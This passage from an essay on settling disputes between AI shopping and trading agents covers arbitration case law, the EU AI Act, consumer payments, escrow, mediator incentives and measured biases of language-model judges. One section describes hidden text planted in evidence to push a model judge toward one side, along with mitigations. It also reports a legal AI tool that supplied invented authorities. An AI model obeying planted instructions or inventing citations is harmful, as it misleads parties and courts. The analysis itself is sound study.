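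The US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) on 9 December 2025 without deciding the AI question. A federal court can't hear a request to cancel an arbitration award merely because the original claims rested on federal law. It can hear a dispute between citizens of different states, but only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The award was for zero dollars, and the judge held that she could not consider the claims LaPaglia had lost when determining the amount at stake. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June 2025. No appeal against the federal dismissal appears to be public.

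The ruling leaves the AI question open, but it matters for small disputes. If the retailer and the data firm were both American, a dispute over a $560 award would normally go to a state court, and the 50 states could answer the AI question differently. But cases under the New York Convention can go to US federal courts whatever the amount.

The Quebec Superior Court did reach the question in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). An arbitrator had dismissed a care provider's claim for about C$1.2 million after finding that the provider had missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. The provider argued that Quebec law forbids contracts from shortening the time for bringing a claim. The argument failed because a court may annul an award only on a short list of grounds, which does not include mistakes about the law.

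The second argument succeeded. Mayer Brown reports that every legal authority in the award's reasoning was invented, including a scholarly article and three court decisions. The arbitrator told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and never checked them. The judge concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated part of his decision, annulled the award and ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator. Minor use of AI would not necessarily have led to annulment. The judge compared AI to a law clerk, who may help while the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning.

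The invented citations made this case easy to prove. Simson (2026) asks in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* how anyone could tell, without such obvious errors, that an arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. A model that cites real cases could write the whole award and leave the losing party with little more evidence than LaPaglia had. Courts may therefore punish careless use of AI more reliably than heavy use.

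Consent in advance offers better protection. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an arbitration award in 1999 as a trainee lawyer in South Africa. The losing company tried to overturn the award when it learned who had drafted it, but the appeal court upheld it because the parties had agreed that the arbitrator's assistant would do substantial work. Parties that agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which drafts an award for a person to revise and sign, could rely on similar reasoning. Their consent would be less useful if the law required a human to decide and the human merely signed the draft.

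If a model decides alone, a court might refuse to treat the decision as an arbitral award. The decision could still bind the parties as a term of their contract, just as courts often enforce a price set by an independent valuer. But the winner would have to sue for breach of contract and could not use the New York Convention. Until a court decides such a case, it is safer to have a human arbitrator sign any award that may need to be enforced abroad.

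### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for those who supply or use these systems. Its high-risk class includes AI that helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. According to techcred (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give arbitration as an example, and a recital of the Act limits the class to procedures with legal effects for the parties.

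High-risk systems remain legal, but their suppliers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027, after EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026. The Act doesn't list a breach of the rules as a reason to annul an award. A losing party might still use a breach as evidence that the procedure was unfair, and nobody knows how courts would respond.

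### Consumers

A business can usually agree to any dispute procedure, but consumers have rights that a seller's terms can't remove. Suppose a shopping agent buys $200 shoes that its user never asked for, from a shop whose terms require arbitration. Under US card rules, as described by Davis Wright Tremaine, if the payment was unauthorised and the user reports it in time, the user typically owes at most $50 on a credit card or $500 on a debit card, and card networks often reduce this to zero. The bank's duty to limit the user's loss comes from statute, so the shop's arbitration clause can't cancel it. The bank may then pass the loss to the shop through a chargeback, unless the shop can show that the user authorised the purchase.

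An agent's mistaken payment may not count as "unauthorised". The user gave the agent the card, and under the debit card rules a payment by a person the consumer gave access to generally counts as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. It is untested whether software counts as such a person. If it does, a user may have less protection from a mistaken agent than from a thief. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises merchants and payment providers that they need a record of what the consumer reviewed and approved, when, and under what conditions, because a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough.

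Courts also refuse to enforce some consumer arbitration clauses. Carlton Fields' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Order Denying Motion to Compel Arbitration* describes a case against the games company Aviagames in which a US appeals court found the arbitration agreement unconscionable, or too unfair to enforce. The court found the same of a clause that would have let the arbitrator decide whether the agreement was fair. In the EU, an agreement made before a dispute arises generally can't force a consumer to use an out-of-court procedure instead of going to court. If a marketplace sends every complaint to an AI panel, the panel's decisions may therefore be final for business users but only provisional for consumers.

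### Collecting through a court or from escrow

If the $800 had been in escrow, the retailer would not have needed a French court at all.

| | Court enforcement | Escrow |
|---|---|---|
| **What the winner needs** | A valid award and a court order | A ruling that the escrow service accepts |
| **Most the winner can recover** | The award, if the loser has enough assets | The money deposited |
| **If the loser is anonymous** | Enforcement usually fails | The payment still goes through |
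| **Usual delay** | Months | Seconds to days |
| **If a court later annuls the ruling** | Enforcement stops | The loser has to recover money already paid |

For small sales, escrow solves most of the problems that agents create. It works against anonymous and judgment-proof sellers, and it doesn't depend on whether a court would call a model's decision an award. But it covers only the deposit. If the bad labels led the retailer to redesign the wrong product at a cost of $20,000, the $800 in escrow would cover little of the loss.

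Fast payment also makes mistakes harder to undo. The Quebec arbitrator issued his award in August 2025, and the court annulled it more than eight months later. If an escrow service had paid out on the day of such an award, the loser would have had to recover the money from the winner. The service could instead wait three months, the usual time limit for challenging an award in both Quebec and US federal courts, but that would delay payment to every honest winner.

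Escrow doesn't put the parties beyond the law either. The loser can still sue the winner for the money, and a court can give orders to a company that runs an escrow service, though it will find it harder to act if the money sits in a program that nobody can alter. Under the Model Law, an automated step such as an agreed remedy isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it, but a court may reject it for other reasons, such as fraud or unfair terms. In practice, escrow means that the loser has to start a case to get the money back, instead of the winner having to start one to collect a court award.

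### New rules or existing law

Lawyers disagree about how much of this needs new rules. In *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming* (2026), Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman argue for building more legal infrastructure. Without it, according to the summary of their argument in AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, courts and regulators will apply doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. They want the companies building this market to develop the infrastructure deliberately, together with the institutions that support it. Consumer Finance Monitor, which interviewed them, reports that they also worry about class actions over one error repeated in thousands or millions of transactions, and about irreversible payments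 in digital currencies.

UNCITRAL, by contrast, assumes in its guide that existing law can handle unexpected outputs, and some of the guide's drafters thought a special rule could interfere with national contract law. The American Arbitration Association, which had publicised McCormack and Hoffman's paper two months earlier, wrote in June 2026 that contract law has long accommodated automated contracting.

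The two positions are compatible in large part, because McCormack and Hoffman worry mostly about proof and consistency, while UNCITRAL's rules concern validity. In the dataset sale, existing law can probably bind both firms once someone shows what the agents accepted and who authorised them. It works less well when an agent accepts the same unusual clause in 100,000 sales, because courts in different places may disagree about whether its principals consented. McCormack's association would supply some of the infrastructure she recommends.

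Contracts can fill part of the gap without new legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could adopt, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. The retailer and the data firm could sign a one-page agreement before their agents first trade. It could make each firm responsible for its agent's orders up to a set amount, name a contact for notices and a human arbitrator, and state how far that arbitrator may use AI. Firms that expect to trade often could spread the cost of this agreement over hundreds of sales, but an agent buying once from a stranger would still have to rely on the marketplace's rules.

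## Who can be trusted to mediate or arbitrate

An agent that relies on a marketplace's rules also relies on whoever applies them. Trusting a mediator or arbitrator can mean trusting it to follow its announced rule, to have no stake in the outcome, to judge competently, or to keep secrets. It can fail at any one of these while meeting the other three.

### Four ways to fail

The settlement mediator in the $1,000 court example has a published rule that sometimes sends two firms to court when both claim to have strong cases. A mediator might instead always propose an equal split to spare them court. It would still be neutral, competent and discreet, but a firm with a weak case would average $553 by claiming to have a strong one and $420 by telling the truth, so the mediator could no longer rely on what firms told it.

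A marketplace that follows its refund rule exactly may still have written the rule to favor itself, for instance by treating every unclear case as a completed sale. A panel of strangers may be honest and discreet, with no stake in the outcome, but unable to tell a correct product-fault label from a wrong one. A mediator that proposes fair terms may still tell the data firm that the retailer needs its labels by Monday, which lets the firm hold out for a better deal.

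How much each kind of trust matters depends on the third party's job. A recommending mediator has to keep its advice private, and an acting mediator has to follow its announced rule. An arbitrator decides who pays, so its competence and its stake in the outcome matter most.

### Mediators with aims of their own

A mediator that is loyal to its clients can still harm other agents. Suppose 15 delivery agents need a shared depot on a one-mile road, with six of them at the west end and nine at the east end. Building in the east gives the lowest total travel distance, six miles. The planner learns the agents' locations only through three brokers, each with five clients. Two of the brokers have three clients in the west and two in the east, and the third has all five in the east. If one of the first two claims that all its clients are in the west, the planner counts eight agents in the west and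 seven in the east, and builds in the west. This reduces the total distance for the lying broker's clients from three miles to two, but raises the total for all 15 agents from six miles to nine.

*Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* (Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz, 2015) shows that the planner can stop brokers from gaining by lying if it takes the best location for each broker's clients, counts that location once per client, and builds at the median. In the example, the depot still goes to the west, though nobody has lied. The total distance under this rule is never more than three times the minimum, and no rule without randomness that keeps both agents and brokers honest can guarantee a better result.

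The worst case resembles an election with badly drawn districts. If 101 brokers have 101 clients each, 51 of the brokers could each have 51 western clients and 50 eastern ones, while the other 50 brokers have only eastern clients. The 2,601 western clients would then outvote the 7,600 eastern ones. Choosing at random from the middle half of the counted locations lowers the guarantee from three times the minimum to twice the minimum. But if brokers report to other brokers, the possible loss grows exponentially with the number of layers.

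Honesty here also depends on what the other party does. An agent does best to tell the truth if its broker does, and a broker does best to tell the truth if its clients do. But if an agent lies, its broker may do best to correct the lie, so neither has a strategy that is best whatever the other does. These brokers want only what is good for their clients. A mediator that itself profits from the outcome could do more harm, and these limits would not apply to it.

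### A platform that earns fees and rules on refunds

Suppose a platform keeps 10% of every completed sale, so that refunding the $800 dataset costs it $80. Let q be the probability, on the evidence, that the buyer deserves a refund. If the platform wrongly refuses one, it loses future business worth B from the buyer. If it wrongly grants one, it loses S from the seller. Refusing costs qB on average and refunding costs (1 − q)S + 80, so the platform does better to refund only if

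q > (S + 80)/(B + S).

If B and S are both $200, the buyer needs a 70% case to win instead of a 50% one. If the seller brings more business than the buyer, so that S is $400 and B is $100, the buyer needs a 96% case, and would need an 80% case even if the platform charged no fee. A platform short of buyers favors buyers instead. If B is $400 and S is $100, it refunds any buyer with a case above 36%.

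Charging the same fee whether or not the buyer gets a refund removes the $80 from the formula, but the platform still has an interest in keeping its more valuable customers. Even a small bias can matter. In the earlier deterrence example, cheap labelling became unprofitable once the seller's chance of losing its payment exceeded 37.5%. If the platform's interests reduce buyers' success rate from 75% to 65%, that chance falls from 42% to about 36%, and cheap labelling becomes profitable again.

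An independent arbitrator can have a similar conflict of interest. In Stone's draft, the arbitrators' 2% fee comes out of the losing party's escrow. In the dataset sale, only the retailer has money in escrow. Unless the data firm also makes a deposit, the arbitrators have an obvious source of payment only if the retailer loses.

### Biases of language-model judges

A language model can favour one side for reasons unrelated to the dispute, even though it earns no fee (its developer may). Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a model chooses the better of two answers to a question, so the results may not apply to commercial claims.

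The order of the answers can change an AI judge's verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models in *Reliability without Validity*. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost equally often, while GPT-5.4 chose one position about 58% of the time and the small Qwen 3 8B did so 69% of the time. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that four older families of open models reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

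Newer models are much less affected by the order of the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two from 2024. These figures count only changes beyond those that occurred when the same question was asked again. An arbitration service can also present each case in both orders and treat a reversal as a warning. Repeating the case in one order isn't enough to reveal a bias toward one position. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts each time, yet it chose one position 62.5% of the time.

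The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict. But they compared answers that already differed in length, and deliberate padding can have a larger effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports scores on a scale where zero is neutral and positive scores show a preference for padded answers. Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for shorter answers. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, all five of the 2026 models penalised padding even when the padded answer was better. A firm that submits a long, repetitive statement might therefore lose a good case.

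The cheapest judges have larger biases. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text, were 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models. The lower cost would appeal to a service that settles $5 disputes. But when the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answer less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

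A model may also favour text from its own family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges supported their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. In *ProactBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 led the second-best model on one measure by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but by only 8.2 and 5.0 points with judges from other companies. *GAUGE* (2026) reports that, relative to a GPT judge, a Claude judge favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, although the ranking of the agents hardly changed.

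Other tests found no such favouritism. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored GPT-5.5 about the same as judges from two other model families did, and matched the human majority 97.1% of the time. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) used fixed marking guides and reference answers, and also found no detectable preference. Clear acceptance criteria might therefore reduce this bias as well as the number of disputes.

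Hiding who wrote what should also help. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated selections of story elements. They rated a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Without labels, the models' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared once the analysis allowed for quality and for judges that barely distinguished between selections.

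### Evidence that addresses the judge

A language model reads its instructions and the parties' evidence as text, and it may mistake one for the other. A document could contain text meant for the model, such as a request to rule for one side, that a human reader would never notice. In the dataset sale, the evidence includes 20,000 reviews written by strangers, so it could contain such text without either firm knowing.

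Even an openly stated opinion can affect a verdict. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study in which adding an observer's opinion to the input changed 12.1% of one typed model's decisions. An arbitration service can label evidence as evidence, remove parts that people can't see, and keep the model from releasing money by itself. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, because the model still has to read whatever it judges.

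### When everyone uses the same model

An arbitrator's preference for familiar text helps neither side if both agents run on the same model as the arbitrator. If only one does, the other firm has a reason to switch to that model. In time, one developer's model might place the order, do the work and judge the result.

The three would probably read a contract the same way, which would prevent some disputes, but they could also share a reading that neither principal intended. Suppose the data firm had labelled the reviews with the arbitrator's model. The arbitrator would repeat many of the firm's mistakes when it relabelled a sample. It might find 98% agreement where a human reviewer found 88%, so the file would pass a 95% test that it should have failed.

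Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If φ is the average correlation between the models' errors, a panel of k models is worth about

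k/[1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, nine models are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of models is worth more than 2.6. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but what matters to a panel is whether they still make the same ones.

Adding judges and reversing the order of answers also do not correct biases that all the judges share, according to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). For example, models' ratings of a text's wordiness correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

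### Comparing the candidates

Each candidate for the role has a different weakness:

| Candidate | Stake | Competence | Accountability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Fees and valuable repeat customers | Has the records, but may not know the trade | Its contracts, the courts and loss of users | Low |
| AI developer | Sells to one or both sides and may share the blame | Knows the model better than the goods | Mostly its contracts | Low |
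| Payment network | Income from payments | Good on authorisation, weak on quality | Network rules and regulators | Low, but higher if contested |
| Arbitration institution | Fees and repeat clients | Can appoint a specialist | Courts can annul an award on limited grounds | High for small claims |
| Public body | Usually little in a private sale | General, with experts if needed | Appeals and political oversight | May be low for the parties, but often slow |
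| Randomly drawn panel | Jurors' rewards and any outside interests | Uneven | Weak if members are anonymous | Low to moderate |

An AI developer could be an awkward choice. If the retailer says its agent misread the order, a ruling in the retailer's favour may be evidence of a fault in the developer's product. The developer may also hold records of both agents' private instructions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that people may see AI systems as less biased than humans, who have relationships and interests of their own. It also raises the question of who is responsible when an AI arbitrator gets a decision wrong. If the developer disclaims liability and the platform says it only followed the model, the losing party has nobody to hold to account.

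The parties can split the job among several candidates. For the $800 dataset, the platform could hold the money and count the rows, a paid specialist could check the labels, and an arbitration institution could hear the rare appeal. The platform would then have no say in whether the labels were good enough, the decision where its financial interest could do the most harm.

### Testing the safeguards

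Safeguards can make an imperfect candidate acceptable, but each one covers only some of the four failures:

| Safeguard | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Departures from the announced rule | A rule that favours its author |
| Random selection | A stake, if a party could otherwise choose a friendly decider | A biased or unskilled pool |
| Written reasons | Incompetence and rule-breaking | Reasons invented after the decision |
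| Appeal | Incompetence and isolated corruption | Errors that both panels share |
| Audit | Rule-breaking, incompetence and signs of a stake | Rulings that nobody can show to be wrong |
| Posted bonds | A stake and rule-breaking | Outside gains larger than the bond |
| Choice by vote | A stake built into the rule | Poor choices and later misconduct |
| Competition | Incompetence, and leaks that customers discover | Favouritism towards repeat customers |

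Published rules work best when the parties can check that the third party followed them. Tewolde and colleagues gave their players the mediator's full plan in advance, and the simulation carried it out. Outside a simulation, secure hardware can provide similar evidence that the third party followed the rules. None of the eight safeguards does much to protect secrecy. Customers rarely find out who leaked, and explaining decisions and auditing them expose the evidence to more people.

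Stone's draft picks arbitrators from an approved list using a verifiable random function, which combines a secret key with the dispute's fingerprint. Anyone can verify the result afterwards, but whoever holds the key can compute it beforehand and could tell a friendly firm how to word its filing to get a favourable panel. Random selection also can't correct for a list in which one operator controls too many arbitrators. An operator that controls 20% of a large list will have a majority on a five-member panel about 6% of the time, rising to about 32% if it controls 40%. The draft suggests drawing arbitrators from different operators, countries and model providers, but acknowledges that one operator could still dominate the list.

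Under the draft, appeals go to five arbitrators instead of three and cost 1.5 times the original filing fee. For the dataset, the fee is $120 and the loser has 12 hours to decide whether to appeal, so a weekend ruling could become final before anyone returns to work. If the arbitrators are models whose errors are as correlated as in Kohli's tests, the five appeal votes are equivalent to about 1.95 independent votes, and the original three to about 1.7.

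Audits deter corruption only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a seller offers an arbitrator $100 for a favourable ruling, auditors re-examine 5% of rulings, and they recognise a bought ruling half the time. The arbitrator's chance of getting caught is 2.5%, so the penalty must exceed $4,000 to outweigh the bribe. Auditors will recognise fewer bought rulings when the order is vague, because either ruling may look reasonable.

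A deposit made in advance lets someone collect that penalty. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for prediction markets in which voters deposit money before ruling on a disputed outcome. Anyone who thinks the vote was wrong can post a bond to send the ruling to a trusted reviewer, who can take the deposits of those who voted wrongly and use them to compensate traders. Any group of voters large enough to decide the result must together deposit at least as much as they could gain. If three of five voters could decide an $800 dispute, each would need to deposit at least $267.

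Honest voters also need a reward for examining the evidence. In simulations based on past disputes, under mid-range cost assumptions, rewards of about $120 or less were enough for 99% of the markets the system accepted. That amount is small for a market worth millions, but it is 15% of the dataset's price.

When a vote is final, a dishonest majority can take money from the honest minority's deposits. In the UMA votes that settle Polymarket disputes, voters lose money if they vote against the winning side. *SoK* (2025) reports that five accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. A March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April had about $7 million in trading. Liu and colleagues report that it paid out as "Yes" even though no qualifying agreement existed.

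Bonds can't settle what an unclear word means. In June 2026, Polymarket users disputed the outcome of a $345 million market on peace with Iran (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The contract required a "permanent" peace deal, and the parties had reached an interim one. If a reviewer took the deposits of everyone who read "permanent" differently than the reviewer did, it would punish some people for an honest interpretation.

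A bond may also be too small because a ruling can be worth more than the sum in dispute. Stone's draft requires arbitrators to consider earlier rulings, so a seller with 10,000 similar $5 jobs could gain thousands of dollars from winning one dispute.

Voting and competition let users avoid a bad mediator only if they can recognise one. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, voters often rejected weak designs, but they were choosing among rules for small games. In a marketplace, sellers could outvote buyers, or one firm could vote through many accounts. When arbitrators compete, a data firm with thousands of sales soon learns which ones favour sellers, while a retailer that buys once has no way to know. If sellers choose the arbitrator, the biased ones may get more business.

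### Who checks the checker?

Auditors and appeal panels, whether people or models, can fail in the same four ways. If every checker needs a checker, the chain either goes on forever or ends with someone nobody checks. Under this regress argument, safeguards seem only to move the need for trust somewhere else.

The parties can settle some questions themselves, without having to trust anyone else. For example, either firm can count the rows in a file or recompute its fingerprint. These checks don't settle questions of quality, such as whether the labels are accurate.

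Another reply is that extra checks can help even if none is perfect. If three reviewers each miss 10% of bad rulings independently, all three will miss one in 1,000. But if 5% of bad rulings would fool every reviewer of the same kind, adding more reviewers of that kind can't bring the share missed below 5%. A human specialist is therefore likely to add more to a panel of language models than another model would.

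The parties can also afford a better, more expensive last checker if they seldom need one, though they still have to trust that checker. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that users dispute only about 1.5% of the outcomes proposed through UMA. Liu and colleagues make a similar saving by using their trusted reviewer only when someone challenges a vote.

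The chain can also loop back to the users, because even the final checker may depend on their business. Suppose an arbitration service makes $2 on each of 50,000 disputes a year. If its customers left after learning that it had sold a ruling, it would lose $100,000 a year. Even a 1% chance of exposure would cost it $1,000 on average, more than the $800 at stake in the dataset sale. The same service might be less trustworthy with a $1 million dispute.

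This last reply depends on users finding out about bad rulings. The retailer may know that it lost without knowing whether the arbitrator took a bribe, made a mistake or reasonably disagreed with it. It could learn more by comparing its case with similar ones, but only if the service published its rulings and enough of the evidence to make sense of them. The parties may have trusted the service to keep some of that evidence secret.
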